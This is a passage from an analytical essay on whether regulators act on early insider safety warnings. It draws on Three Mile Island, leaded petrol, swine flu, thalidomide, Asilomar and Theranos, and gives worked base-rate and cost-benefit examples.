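The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny, described the fault as a lack of "closure". It found that people often raised important safety issues and studied them to some depth but did not carry them through to a decision, and that the lessons did not reach those who most needed them. Michelson's analysis and the NRC official's note failed in this way. Creswell's persistence may have been about to produce a response, but too late to matter. Throughout this time, the remedy was an inexpensive letter telling operators to leave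 the pumps running.

The Commission also gives one reason such an easy step seemed unimportant. The NRC and the industry had concentrated on the worst equipment failure they could think of, the sudden break of a huge pipe. In that accident, machines have to respond before people can. Officials assumed that if the plant could survive a large break, they did not have to worry much about small leaks. But small leaks are more likely, unfold slowly and depend on what the operators do. Roger Mattson, a division director at the NRC, testified that his colleagues had regarded the operator as "a force for good". They believed that leaving operators out of the analysis made it more cautious. A memo about operators making an accident worse did not easily fit that assumption.

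Unlike NRC officials in 1978, the inquiry's investigators knew which valve had stuck, so they could search for every document about small leaks and confused operators. They did not count how many other safety concerns were circulating in the agency, or how many of those deserved a letter to every plant. If there were hundreds, it is easier to understand why officials missed this one, and if few were sound, some discounting could be reasonable. That would still not excuse officials for failing to act on a concern that three people had reached independently and that a real incident supported.

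### What voters reward

An official who understands a warning still needs money and political backing to act on it. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, looked for signs of that backing in the five American presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. Using data from most of the country's 3,141 counties, they compared each county's vote for the president's party with federal spending there over the previous three years, both on natural disaster relief and on preparedness, such as flood control and grants to reduce future damage. Their model accounts for each county's lasting characteristics and for national swings, so a county that always floods or always votes Republican should not distort the result.

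Relief spending won votes for the president's party, but preparedness spending had no detectable effect. Because spending was very uneven, it was measured as the natural logarithm of one plus dollars per person. Each one-unit increase in relief on that scale was associated with an extra 0.454 percentage points for the party. If relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the measure rose by ln 11 − ln 2, or about 1.7 units, and the party gained about 0.77 points. On this estimate, the party gained one vote for every $27,000 of relief. The estimated effect of preparedness spending was slightly negative, at −0.136, with a standard error of 0.104, which is too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

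Preparedness nevertheless seems to have been an excellent investment. A 1 percent increase in preparedness spending was associated with about 0.105 percent less damage in the next election cycle. Since damage averaged $47 billion a cycle, spending $6.7 million more saved about $49 million, or a little over $7 for each dollar. Healy and Malhotra estimate a return of about $15 per dollar over the life of the projects. They acknowledge that these figures are averages. The best unfunded project would probably return less, but it would have to return far less to justify the actual budget. Between 1985 and 2004 the federal government spent about $3 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

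Some evidence suggests that officials noticed what the public cared about. Staff at the Federal Emergency Management Agency told researchers that the emphasis on relief had grown partly because critics of the response to the Loma Prieta earthquake and Hurricane Andrew focused on failures to help victims. More surprisingly, counties that suffered more damage did not get significantly more preparedness money in the same period. Harm apparently did not prompt officials to spend more on preparedness, although the view that regulators wait for harm implies that it would.

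The reason voters behave like this is less certain. Healy and Malhotra found that only direct payments to individuals won votes, while collective relief such as clearing debris did not. Perhaps people simply like receiving money. If so, voters would have little reason to reward regulators either, because recalling a product or refusing a licence doesn't pay them anything. Or perhaps voters can't picture the damage that a flood barrier prevented. Healy and Malhotra checked whether voters rewarded preparedness projects finished within a single presidential term, or only very large ones, and found no sign of either. They had no data on media coverage, so they could not test whether voters had heard of the projects.

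Voters may also want prevention without knowing how to reward it, because it is easier to see that a flooded family needs help than to judge whether a particular barrier was worth building. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a policy brief based on research by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, argues that legislators underestimate the public's interest in preparedness. If that is right, politicians are partly responsible for the short-sightedness. Voters could still fail to reward preparedness, since people may favour a policy without voting on it.

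None of this research concerns insider warnings. The study is fairly strong evidence about the incentives of elected officials, but only indirect evidence about safety regulators. The heads of those agencies are not elected, though the president and Congress choose them and set the agencies' budgets.

### Leaded petrol and the burden of proof

Some officials took the danger of leaded petrol seriously but had no power to act. In 1921 engineers at General Motors discovered that a compound called tetraethyl lead stopped car engines from knocking. In October 1922, four months before the first motorist bought the fuel, William Mansfield Clark, a chemist at the US Public Health Service, warned that lead from exhausts could become a serious menace to health on busy streets.

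That December the Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, wrote to the industry to ask about the risk. Thomas Midgley, who had led the research at General Motors, replied that the company had considered the question very seriously, although it had no experimental data. He expected lead to be undetectable on the average street. Early in 1923 Midgley took time off to recover from lead poisoning. The Bureau of Mines carried out the first substantial government study. General Motors paid for it, and the Bureau later agreed to let the makers of the additive approve its findings before publication.

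In October 1924, workers making the additive at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey became delirious, and five of them died. New York City and several other places banned the fuel, Cumming called a conference in Washington for 20 May 1925, and the manufacturers suspended sales. These were responses to the poisoning of workers who had handled the concentrated additive. Clark had in mind a different harm: the public would breathe small amounts of lead from exhausts for decades. Nobody had yet shown that this hurt anyone.

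The main dispute at the conference was therefore whether critics had to prove the additive dangerous or manufacturers had to prove it safe. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist who had studied exhaust gases, feared that the fuel would poison people slowly and that they would recognise the harm only once it was in use almost everywhere. Robert Kehoe, a scientist working for the manufacturers, answered that they would stop selling the additive if anyone demonstrated an actual hazard, but should not have to stop because of an opinion. Frank Howard, who spoke for the company that marketed the additive, called it an apparent "gift of God" that the country could not give up because of fears.

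Kehoe's offer required evidence that could come only from people who had already breathed the fumes for years, so the public would have to take the risk before anyone could show that it existed.

The Public Health Service could not have banned the fuel nationally even if Cumming had sided with Henderson, because no law gave it that power. Cumming appointed a committee of experts, which had about seven months to do its work. The committee examined 252 men, mostly drivers and garage workers, and found no definite case of lead poisoning from the fuel. It reported in January 1926 that there were no good grounds for prohibiting the fuel, but warned that wider use over a longer period might produce a different result and urged the government to continue the research. Sales resumed that year.

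The government left most of that research to the industry. For about four decades, Kehoe's laboratory at the University of Cincinnati, which the industry largely funded, dominated the study of lead and health. Kehoe found lead in the bodies of people in a Mexican village without cars, and took this as a sign that some lead in the body was natural and harmless. The villagers, however, ate from lead-glazed pottery. The geochemist Clair Patterson mounted a serious challenge only in 1965, when he argued that typical lead levels in modern people were far above natural levels. The United States began to phase out leaded petrol in the 1970s and banned it for road vehicles in 1996.

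Kehoe may have believed everything he said, but companies can also create doubt on purpose. An executive at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote in 1969 that "doubt is our product". Even without deception, uncertainty will usually keep a product on sale if the law requires officials to prove harm and the manufacturer pays for most of the studies.

### The regulator or its rules

If a careful and reasonably brave official with the same job, powers, budget and information would have acted, the fault lies mainly with the regulator rather than the rules. At the NRC, such a person would have sent the letter, because the agency had ample power over the plants it licensed and had both Michelson's analysis and its own official's warning. The aviation regulator could likewise have made the DC-10 repairs compulsory. Misreading near misses, normalising deviations and failing to bring an issue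 to a decision are also the regulator's faults, although they can belong to the whole organisation rather than to anyone in particular.

More rules might not have helped the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island thought the NRC's regulations were already so long and complex that they could work against safety, because everyone put immense effort into complying with them and treated compliance as if it were safety.

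Leaded petrol would probably have stayed on sale in 1925 even with the same official in Cumming's place. The fault lay mainly with Congress, which had given no federal body the power to ban the fuel or to make its manufacturers show that it was safe. Electoral pressure to favour relief also comes from outside the agency. Dependence on industry data can come from outside the agency or from within it, since some regulators have no legal right to demand tests, while others have the right and do not use it.

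The right remedy depends on why officials discount a warning. The European Environment Agency proposes that officials act on reasonable grounds for concern, which is aimed at cases like leaded petrol, where the demand for proof protected the product. This would have done little for Michelson, because nobody at the NRC told him his proof was inadequate, and what he needed was someone whose job was to answer him.

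Even with leaded petrol, the rules do not fully explain how officials responded. The 1926 committee had asked the government to keep studying the fuel. The Public Health Service did not need the power to ban anything to do that, but it did need money and enough interest in the results to keep asking Congress for it.

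## The view that officials are right to discount most warnings

The view that officials are right to discount most warnings depends on how many other safety concerns were circulating at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a number the Three Mile Island investigators did not collect. If an agency receives hundreds of warnings and most are mistaken, an official who acts on all of them will spend most of the agency's money on dangers that do not exist. Giving each warning little weight may then be good judgment, even though it will occasionally end in a disaster that someone had warned about in writing.

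### Signals and noise

The best-known argument for this view comes from military history. In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), the American strategist Roberta Wohlstetter studied why Japan's attack in December 1941 took the United States by surprise. She called the evidence that pointed to the attack "signals" and the mass of irrelevant or misleading evidence "noise". According to *Nuclear Heuristics* (Zarate and Sokolski 2009), a collection of writings by Wohlstetter and her husband, she found that American officials had the relevant signals but could not pick them out from the noise. Officials also had good evidence for all the wrong interpretations. Messages that looked like unmistakable warnings after the attack had been ambiguous before it, and some had even seemed inconsistent with an attack on Hawaii. Psychologists have since reproduced this effect of hindsight in experiments.

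Noise explains why officials are unsure, but it does not justify waiting until they are sure. In the foreword to Wohlstetter's book, the economist Thomas Schelling wrote that surprise arises partly because people do not act decisively until they feel certain that the moment has come, and by then it is "usually too late" (quoted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on strategic surprise*, 2018).

In *Analysis, War, and Decision*, Betts (1978) argued that no reorganisation can prevent failures of warning, because the evidence is ambiguous, reforms decay, and most proposed remedies create new problems. For example, analysts who routinely assume the worst will miss fewer attacks but raise more false alarms, and their superiors will learn to ignore their warnings.

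This supports the second view only in part. Betts attributed the major failures mainly to the psychology of leaders, who often dismiss correct estimates. Such failures may be inevitable, but they are still mistakes. Signals are also unusually noisy in war because the enemy tries to hide the danger. The DC-10's cargo door, by contrast, was not designed to deceive inspectors, although manufacturers can also obscure a danger, as the makers of leaded petrol did.

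### How a good warner can usually be wrong

Suppose insiders look into 1,000 possible dangers, of which 5 percent, or 50, are real. They warn officials about 80 percent of the real ones and 20 percent of the unreal ones. Officials then receive 40 correct warnings and 190 false alarms. The base rate, meaning the share of warnings that turn out to be correct, is 40 out of 230, or about 17 percent:

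(0.80 × 0.05) / (0.80 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.95) = 0.04 / 0.23 ≈ 0.17

These insiders are fairly good judges, since they are right about four out of five dangers. Most of their warnings are still false, but only because unreal dangers are far more common than real ones.

The same example shows Betts's problem. If the agency encourages insiders to speak up sooner, they might report 95 percent of the real dangers and 40 percent of the unreal ones. Officials would hear about seven or eight more real dangers but also receive 190 more false alarms, and the share of warnings that are correct would fall to 11 percent.

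Even so, a warning that is probably wrong can be valuable. In the original example, a danger has a 5 percent chance of being real before anyone has assessed it. That chance rises to 17 percent if an insider warns about it, and falls to 1.3 percent if the insider looks into it and says nothing. An official who dismisses the warning because most warnings are false is treating a 17 percent chance as zero.

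All these rates are invented, and real insiders may do better. The share of warnings that are correct depends heavily on how often insiders raise false alarms. If they flagged only 5 percent of unreal dangers instead of 20 percent, 46 percent of their warnings would be correct. People who could lose their jobs for speaking up, as David Lochridge lost his at OceanGate, probably don't do so lightly, which is some reason to expect fewer false alarms. But the people most willing to take that risk may also be the most easily alarmed. The European Environment Agency's second volume includes a study of 88 alleged false alarms, one of the few attempts to count false alarms instead of guessing how common they are.

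A warning is also more likely to be right when several insiders give it independently. At the original rates, a danger reported by two people has a 46 percent chance of being real, and one reported by three has a 77 percent chance. An agency that files each report separately, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in effect did, loses this information. Warnings that rest on the same evidence add less, so those from three engineers who have read the same faulty test report are closer to one warning than to three.

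### When to act on a warning that is probably wrong

A simple decision rule is to act when

*p* × *L* > *C*

where *p* is the probability that the danger is real, *L* is the loss that the action would avoid if it is, and *C* is the cost of acting, including any harm the action does. At a probability of 17 percent, acting is worthwhile if the avoidable loss is more than about six times the cost. Only the avoidable part of the loss counts, so a measure that would prevent half the deaths gets credit for half.

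Blum and Paté-Cornell (2016), in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, applied similar reasoning to Pearl Harbor. They found that the various possible attacks were fairly unlikely, but that the consequences were serious enough that such an analysis would have been useful to decision-makers. The Japanese fleet's radio silence, which people misread at the time, also provided considerable information in their model.

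The rule can justify acting on every warning even when most are false. Suppose each of the 40 real dangers would cause $10 million of harm, which officials can prevent by acting. The table compares four ways of handling the 230 warnings. In the last, officials spend $200,000 investigating each warning and correctly identify 90 percent of the real dangers and 90 percent of the false alarms.

| Response | Cost | Harm avoided | Net benefit |
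|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore every warning | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Take a $1 million precaution each time | $230 million | $400 million | $170 million |
| Take a $3 million precaution each time | $690 million | $400 million | −$290 million |
| Investigate first, then take the $3 million precaution where the danger seems real | $211 million | $360 million | $149 million |

Officials who had to either ignore every warning or act on every one would do better to ignore them all if the precaution cost $3 million each time. If it cost $1 million, they would do better to act, even though five out of six warnings are false. The second view is therefore a much stronger argument against bans than against sending a letter or asking a manufacturer for its test results. The letter that might have prevented the accident at Three Mile Island was cheap enough to be worth sending even if the warning was quite unlikely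 to be true.

Investigation can make even an expensive precaution worthwhile, because officials need to take it in only about 55 cases instead of 230. An agency that investigates every warning and heeds only a quarter of them may therefore be doing what it should. But investigations compete for staff, and many false alarms make backlogs longer. The investigator who received Lochridge's complaint about OceanGate had a backlog and never started work on the complaint.

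### The 1976 swine flu programme

Acting on a warning can itself kill people. Aaron Wildavsky, an American political scientist, argued that precautions can harm people directly or by delaying or forbidding something that would have helped them. The US government's response to swine flu in 1976 is one of the better-documented examples. The warning was about a disease rather than a technology, and it came from experts who worked for the government or advised it and had no trouble reaching the people in charge. The case therefore mainly shows what can happen when officials heed a warning that turns out to be false.

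In January 1976 recruits at Fort Dix, an Army training centre in New Jersey, fell ill with influenza, and one of them died. The federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) identified the virus in four of them as swine flu. It resembled the virus that experts blamed for the pandemic of 1918, which killed about 500,000 Americans. Few people under 50 were likely to have any protection against it. Blood tests suggested that as many as 500 recruits had caught it, apparently from one another. But health officials who searched elsewhere in New Jersey, at other Army camps and abroad found no further spread between people.

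*The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), written at the request of the health secretary who inherited the programme, reconstructs what happened next from files and interviews. On 10 March a committee of outside experts met at the CDC. Most of those present seem to have privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2 and 20 percent, while the influenza specialist Edwin Kilbourne thought one very likely. They did not discuss these figures, which they regarded as personal judgment rather than science.

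One member, Russell Alexander, asked what evidence would make them stockpile the vaccine instead of giving it to everyone, but nobody answered. CDC staff had already rejected stockpiling because the vaccine took two weeks to work, and they feared that air travellers would spread the virus faster than that.

The warning became more alarming as it moved up the government. The CDC's director, David Sencer, wrote a memo calling widespread swine flu a "strong possibility". The health secretary, David Mathews, asked for the probability and was told it was unknown. Mathews took this to mean that it was above zero, and he thought that was enough reason to act, since no politician could later defend inaction to voters by saying the chance was only 2 or 5 percent. On 15 March, five days after the experts met, Mathews told the budget director that the virus was projected to kill a million Americans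 that year.

President Gerald Ford met a group of scientists on 24 March and asked whether anyone objected to vaccinating the whole country. Nobody spoke, although one scientist later regretted keeping quiet. Ford announced the programme that afternoon and asked Congress for $135 million. Vaccinations began on 1 October and reached more than 40 million people in eleven weeks, twice as many as in any earlier flu season. In that time only one person, in Missouri, caught swine flu without a direct link to pigs.

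In November a doctor in Minnesota reported that a vaccinated patient had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a paralysis that is occasionally fatal. More reports followed, and the government suspended the programme on 16 December. According to *Guillain-Barre syndrome following vaccination in the National Influenza Immunization Program* (1979), a national search found 1,098 people who developed the syndrome between October and January, 532 of whom had recently been vaccinated. Some of the 532 would have developed it anyway. The study put the extra risk at just under one case per 100,000 vaccinations, which implies that the programme caused roughly 400 cases. Neustadt and Fineberg estimated one death per two million vaccinations, or about 20 deaths.

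Health officials found almost no swine flu anywhere in the months before vaccinations began, so the vaccine does not explain why the pandemic never came. Krause (2006), who headed the federal institute for infectious diseases in 1976 and supported the programme, calls the outbreak a false alarm in *The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics*. He cites a calculation, made only later, that each infected person passed the virus to just 1.1 or 1.2 others, probably too few for a major epidemic.

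Neustadt and Fineberg found seven main faults, including experts' overconfidence in theories based on very little evidence. Their most useful criticism is that Sencer combined two decisions. The government had to decide quickly whether to make the vaccine, because manufacturers needed a new supply of eggs to grow it in, but it did not have to decide in March whether to inject everyone. It could have made the vaccine and announced what would trigger its use, such as a second outbreak of a certain size. Neustadt and Fineberg did not conclude that officials should have ignored the warning, but they thought a smaller response would have served the country well even if swine flu had returned.

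Sencer and Millar (2006), in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, defend the programme they had run. They argue that it is better to overreact than underreact when lives are at stake, and that $137 million, their figure for the budget, was little compared with the cost of a pandemic. They had reputations to protect, and Sencer had lost his CDC job over the programme, but their worry that the virus would spread too fast for a delayed campaign is reasonable. Leading sceptics told Neustadt and Fineberg that they could have planned and completed vaccinations within two months of a second outbreak, but neither side could test its claim. Even Sencer and Millar accept that the decision to start vaccinating because of the Fort Dix outbreak alone deserves serious debate.

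The decision rule suggests why the unstated probabilities mattered so much. Leaving side effects aside, at a 20 percent chance of a pandemic the $135 million was worth spending if it would avoid at least $675 million in losses. At a 2 percent chance, it would have to avoid at least $6.75 billion. For a repeat of 1918, the virus would have had to be severe as well as widespread. If each had a 2 percent chance, which Neustadt and Fineberg suggest some experts may have had in mind, the combined chance was 1 in 2,500, and the programme would have had to avoid losses of about $340 billion. People who agreed on the evidence could reach opposite conclusions depending on which of these cases they had in mind, and nobody required them to specify it.

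The programme also made later warnings less credible. Reporters had regarded the CDC as one of the last federal agencies above suspicion, and Neustadt and Fineberg feared that the public would suspect it of crying wolf when it next proposed something new. When the government proposed a permanent flu programme in 1978, some members of a Senate subcommittee scoffed that it came from "the same folks who brought us swine flu". This loss of credibility after a false alarm is easy to overlook because it harms whoever needs the next correct warning.

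### The Red Flag Acts

Britain's early traffic laws are a common example of precaution that held back a useful technology. In the 1860s, steam-powered road vehicles weighing up to 14 tons were frightening horses and blocking narrow lanes. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (Lindsey, 2026) describes how Parliament responded with the Locomotive Act of 1865. The Act required a crew of three for each vehicle, with one walking at least 60 yards ahead carrying a red flag, and limited speeds to four miles an hour on open roads and two in towns. One member of Parliament objected that slower engines would obstruct traffic even more.

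The rules were understandable for a 14-ton steam engine, but by the 1880s and 1890s inventors were building petrol cars that weighed about a ton, and the law treated them the same way. Critics had ridiculed the restrictions since the 1870s, but Parliament did not repeal the flag requirement until 1896, when it raised the speed limit to 14 miles an hour. Many writers have argued that the delay lost Britain its early lead in car-making.

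This example supports the second view less than it seems to. Members of Parliament were already citing fatal accidents in 1865, so the law was not a response to an early warning. Insiders were not its main supporters either, since operators of horse-drawn carriages and railways had lobbied hard for it to protect their business. Lindsey, who uses the Acts to caution legislators against acting on speculative fears about AI, says that proving the damage to British industry is beyond the article's scope. These accounts include no estimate of how many accidents the law prevented. The article's other examples are American laws on steamboats and on food and medicines that were too weak to prevent the harm.

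The more convincing criticism is that Parliament kept the rule for 31 years while the vehicles changed. A precaution that officials can reverse in theory does little harm only if somebody has a reason to review it. Carriage operators knew exactly what they would lose from repeal, but the people who would have benefited from earlier cars could not easily know what they were missing.

### Losses that nobody can undo

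The decision rule covers only two options, acting now and never acting. Officials can usually also wait and learn more, and the value of waiting depends on what they can undo later. Nobody can take a vaccine back out of 40 million people, so there was a strong case for storing it until a second outbreak. But officials could have halted sales of leaded petrol and allowed them again a few years later, whereas nobody could remove the lead that people had already breathed in. When officials can reverse a restriction but not the harm, they should act at a lower probability of harm than the simple rule suggests, because waiting for proof means accepting part of that harm.

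This is the most serious objection to the second view, but officials can take it too far. Reuel Stallones, another expert at the March 1976 meeting, later explained the committee's reasoning with a table of four outcomes. Public health suffered avoidable harm in only one of them, a pandemic without a vaccination programme, so the committee concluded that it had to recommend a programme. The table left out the probability of a pandemic and the possibility of harm from the vaccine. By the same reasoning, officials would have to act on every warning of a terrible and irreversible loss, however unlikely the loss and however expensive or harmful the precaution.

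## The view that regulators act early when law and evidence allow it

According to the conditional view, regulators act before harm when the law and the evidence make it possible, and often fail to when they don't. The outcome therefore depends largely on the warning, and officials ignore the differences between warnings if they act on every warning of terrible harm or discount them all. On this view, it makes little sense to ask whether regulators in general are good at listening.

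The cases described so far suggest five conditions that favour early action:

- The producer bears the burden of proof, so an official who is merely unconvinced can stop the product. With leaded petrol, critics had to prove the danger.
- An agency has authority over the danger, as the Public Health Service did not in 1925.
- An official can check the claim with evidence that is within reach.
- The remedy costs little compared with the harm, like the letter that might have prevented the accident at Three Mile Island.
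- The warning reaches the right person in a form that persuades.

Only a legislature can do much to change the burden of proof or an agency's authority, but insiders can make their warnings easier to check by saying where the evidence is.

### Warnings as attempts to persuade

The most developed research on delivery comes from the study of war. Meyer, Otto and colleagues (2010), in *Recasting the Warning-Response Problem*, treat a warning as an attempt to persuade somebody, which can fail even if the information is correct. Brante, De Franco and colleagues (2011), in *Worse, Not Better?*, a paper by the same four researchers on the European Union, divide the process into four tasks, each with two tests:

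1. Someone forecasts the danger. The forecast should be accurate, and relevant enough to help an official decide, which usually means saying what may happen, when and how probably.
2. Someone communicates the forecast as a warning. It has to resonate, by addressing what the official cares about with evidence that the official trusts, and it has to come from a credible source.
3. Officials rank it against everything else that needs attention, by importance and urgency.
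4. Officials consider whether action is feasible, and whether it is proportionate to the danger.

Failure at one task tends to undermine later ones. Analysts and officials also remember their past dealings, so an analyst who warns too often finds it harder to be heard. But a source can be credible without being neutral, because officials who know an adviser's politics can allow for the bias. This is one reason close political advisers tend to have more influence than neutral intelligence analysts. Brante and colleagues also write that the best time to use a remedy is often too early to win political support for it, a problem many engineers would recognize.

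Researchers examined warnings about conflicts in Estonia, Macedonia, Georgia, Kosovo, Darfur, Rwanda and northern Iraq, according to *Study investigates conflict prevention warnings*, an EU research notice from CORDIS. This sample is better than a list of disasters because it includes places where governments acted early, such as Macedonia in 2001, when they had fresh memories of Kosovo. According to PeaceLab, one of the most successful warnings the team found described the human suffering but also explained how the conflict would affect evangelical Christian voters and might lose the government votes.

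In 2019 the group published a book, *Warning about War*. Its theory chapter, *A Theory of Conflict Warning as Persuasion in Foreign Policy* (Meyer, De Franco and Otto, 2019), explains that a warning may combine claims about what will happen, why it matters to the recipient and what to do. The concluding chapter, *When Are Warnings Heeded and What Can Warners Do?* (2019), lists six main factors that explain success: how hard the case is to diagnose, how much a government has at stake in the country, the ability and credibility of the insiders who warn, the involvement of a few highly credible outsiders, competition from other issues, and officials' existing policy leanings. Meyer said at the King's College London event *When and why are warnings about violent conflict heeded?* (2019) that these findings challenge accounts that mainly blame officials for lacking the will to act.

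The model covers three of the five conditions: how checkable a claim is, what the remedy costs, and how the warning is delivered. It barely covers burden of proof or authority, because foreign ministers mostly decide for themselves whether a warning deserves a response, whereas a safety regulator works under a statute that may forbid or require one. The model also explains which warnings persuade officials, not which are correct. David Sencer's 1976 memo on swine flu would have scored well on urgency, importance and credibility, but the possible pandemic it warned of did not occur.

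### Thalidomide

Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist, joined the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on 1 August 1960. About a month later, her supervisors gave her an application from the William S. Merrell Company to sell thalidomide, a sleeping pill already popular in Europe. Kelsey recalls in *Autobiographical Reflections* that they chose it for her because she was new and it looked easy.

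The FDA could refuse a new drug if the company had not shown it was safe. It had 60 days to object, after which approval was automatic. But a reviewer could declare an application incomplete and list what was missing, and the company then had to resubmit it. Three people reviewed each drug, and an objection from any one of them could hold it up.

All three found faults in the evidence for thalidomide. The chemist, Lee Geismar, read German and noticed mistakes in the company's translations. The pharmacologist pointed out that the drug looked harmless in animals but that they absorbed it poorly. Kelsey thought that many of the roughly thirty doctors' reports were testimonials rather than scientific studies. She had no particular reason to think the drug was dangerous, but according to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026), Merrell had not proved that it was safe.

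Kelsey first saw evidence of harm in early 1961, in a letter that a doctor named Leslie Florence had published in the *British Medical Journal*. Some patients who had taken thalidomide for a long time had developed peripheral neuritis, a painful and possibly permanent nerve condition in the arms and feet. Merrell's representative, Joseph Murray, had also seen the letter but had not mentioned it. In May, Kelsey wrote to him that the burden of proving the drug safe "lies with the applicant", and complained that he had not been forthright. Murray rang her superior, Ralph Smith, called her letter somewhat libellous and asked whether the FDA might reconsider it. Smith told him that the agency backed Kelsey, according to UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe*.

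The nerve damage led Kelsey to ask whether the drug was safe in pregnancy, since a drug that could injure an adult in a few months might injure a fetus over nine. Doctors had also recently found that several other medicines harmed babies. Merrell had studied the drug only in late pregnancy. It offered to put a warning on the label, and Murray argued that with so many users in Europe, somebody would have noticed any problem. European doctors had noticed a rise in babies born with severely shortened limbs but had not yet connected it with the drug.

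On 30 November 1961 Murray told the FDA that the German manufacturer was withdrawing thalidomide because it might cause birth defects. Kelsey was surprised, because her concern about pregnancy had been theoretical and she had not been thinking of missing arms and legs. Merrell withdrew its application the following March.

Warsh (2018), citing the historian Daniel Carpenter, points out that Kelsey belonged to a team applying new professional standards, as Kelsey herself emphasised, although she is often portrayed as a lone heroine. This fits the conditional view, on which another competent reviewer under the same rules would probably have done much the same. The FDA also had few staff for this work, with seven full-time and four part-time employees reviewing every new drug in the country, by WETA's count.

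It is less clear that the FDA heeded a warning. It first refused the drug before anyone had warned it, and Florence's later letter was about a different harm, nerve damage. The main protection for Americans was a rule under which badly supported applications failed. Luck also helped. Kelsey suspected that Merrell had prepared its application carelessly because it expected easy approval. If Merrell had submitted thirty good studies and a label warning of nerve damage, thalidomide might well have been on sale in the United States before November 1961.

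The FDA's authority also had a large gap, because Merrell could give the drug to doctors for testing without the agency's permission. Merrell had named only thirty or forty of these doctors in its application. In April 1962, after the cardiologist Helen Taussig showed Kelsey photographs of affected children in Germany, the FDA asked for a complete list, which had more than 1,000 names. Merrell had told many of these doctors that approval was close and that they need not bother much with records. The FDA eventually identified about 17 affected births in the United States and probably missed others. Roughly ten of the 17 were linked to these supplies, and the rest to pills obtained abroad.

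This gap is better evidence for the conditional view than the refusal is, because the agency, the drug and the year were the same. The agency acted early on sales, where it had authority and Merrell had to prove safety, and late on trials, where neither was true. Congress gave it control over trials in October 1962. The argument about drug reform had lasted five or six years, and the birth defects ended it almost at once. So the view that regulators wait for harm may be partly right about legislatures even when it is wrong about agencies.

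### Recombinant DNA

The warnings about recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining genetic material from different organisms, came from the people who were inventing it. In 1971 Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, was planning to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist, rang Berg to object, and Berg postponed that part of the work.

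Two years later, scientists at a conference learned that a new enzyme made it fairly easy to join DNA from almost any two sources. They wrote to the National Academy of Sciences asking for a committee on the hazards. Fredrickson (1991), a former director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), recounts the committee's work in his history, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*. Berg chaired the committee, and in July 1974 it asked scientists everywhere to hold off on experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and on those that would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA from bacteria or other viruses. It also asked the NIH, which funded much of this research, to set up an advisory group and write guidelines.

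About 150 people met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide how the work could resume. Cobb (2025) recounts in *Money and murder* that they were excited by the possibilities but also terrified of accidentally creating new diseases. On the last morning they agreed on a provisional statement that matched safeguards to the estimated risk of each experiment, with only four or five votes against. The next day the NIH's new advisory committee adopted it as interim rules for laboratories with federal funding. The NIH issued full guidelines in June 1976.

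No other case here moved so quickly from warning to rule. The people who gave the warning had drafted the rules and would be bound by them. The NIH could apply the rules to its grants without a new law from Congress, but it could not have forced a privately funded company to follow them.

Critics object to this closeness. Berg chose the participants, nearly all of them molecular biologists, and reporters had to agree to publish nothing until the meeting ended. The group Science for the People argued in an open letter, whose signatories included molecular biologists, that the profession could not regulate itself wisely and that the public should take part. The conference never formally discussed the letter. Botelho notes that scholars of science have long criticised Asilomar as insular self-regulation. According to an anniversary essay republished by the Center for Genetics and Society, the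 meeting's main legacy is the idea that scientists should govern themselves.

Fredrickson's account gives this criticism some support. On the third evening, a panel of lawyers described the lawsuits and outside regulators that the scientists might face, which strengthened their resolve to show that they could finish the job alone. The biologists may therefore have acted early partly because they expected someone else to step in if they didn't. Still, the rules imposed real limits. They assigned some common experiments to secure laboratories that few universities had, which dismayed people who wanted to do them.

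The feared diseases never appeared. Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015) reports that the NIH relaxed its rules as laboratories gained experience, and Fredrickson dates the first substantial relaxation to the end of 1978. By this report's definitions, the warning was probably a heeded false alarm. The case therefore shows that officials can act early on a warning, but not that doing so prevented harm.

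Fredrickson argues that a fair judgment of Asilomar must ignore both the later benefits and the absence of the feared hazards. In 1975 nobody could check the danger without doing some of the experiments in question. With so little known, a pause of several months and temporary restrictions were a fairly modest precaution. Officials relaxed the restrictions within a few years, unlike the red-flag rule for British cars. The affected scientists understood exactly what burdens they faced and had direct access to the agency that could lift the restrictions.

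### Theranos

Theranos was an American start-up that sold blood tests to the public. In 2015 Erika Cheung, a former laboratory employee, wrote to the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the main federal regulator of clinical laboratories. Her letter led to an inspection that autumn.

On 25 January 2016 CMS sent Theranos a list of deficiencies and said some were serious enough to put patients' health in immediate jeopardy. Fortune (2016) reported that the company had ten days to respond. According to Dark Daily (2016), a trade publication, CMS found the reply incomplete and said it showed "a lack of understanding" of the federal requirements. CMS later imposed sanctions.

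This was too late for some patients. The inspectors found that Theranos had kept running tests when its own quality checks gave erratic results. Fortune (2016) reported that 81 patients received blood-cell results without adequate quality control in one six-month period. A wrong result can lead a doctor to give unnecessary treatment or withhold treatment the patient needs. Cheung's warning, like Lucy Deane's report on asbestos dust, came early for some people but after others had already been exposed.

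Her letter would not have scored especially well on the persuasion model, because she was a junior former employee without the personal trust and long record that Meyer's team found in effective warners. But CMS did not have to trust her, which probably mattered more. Its inspectors had the right to enter the laboratory and read the quality-control records, which they could compare with a written standard. Foreign ministries can rarely check a forecast of war this way, which may be why a source's reputation matters so much to them.

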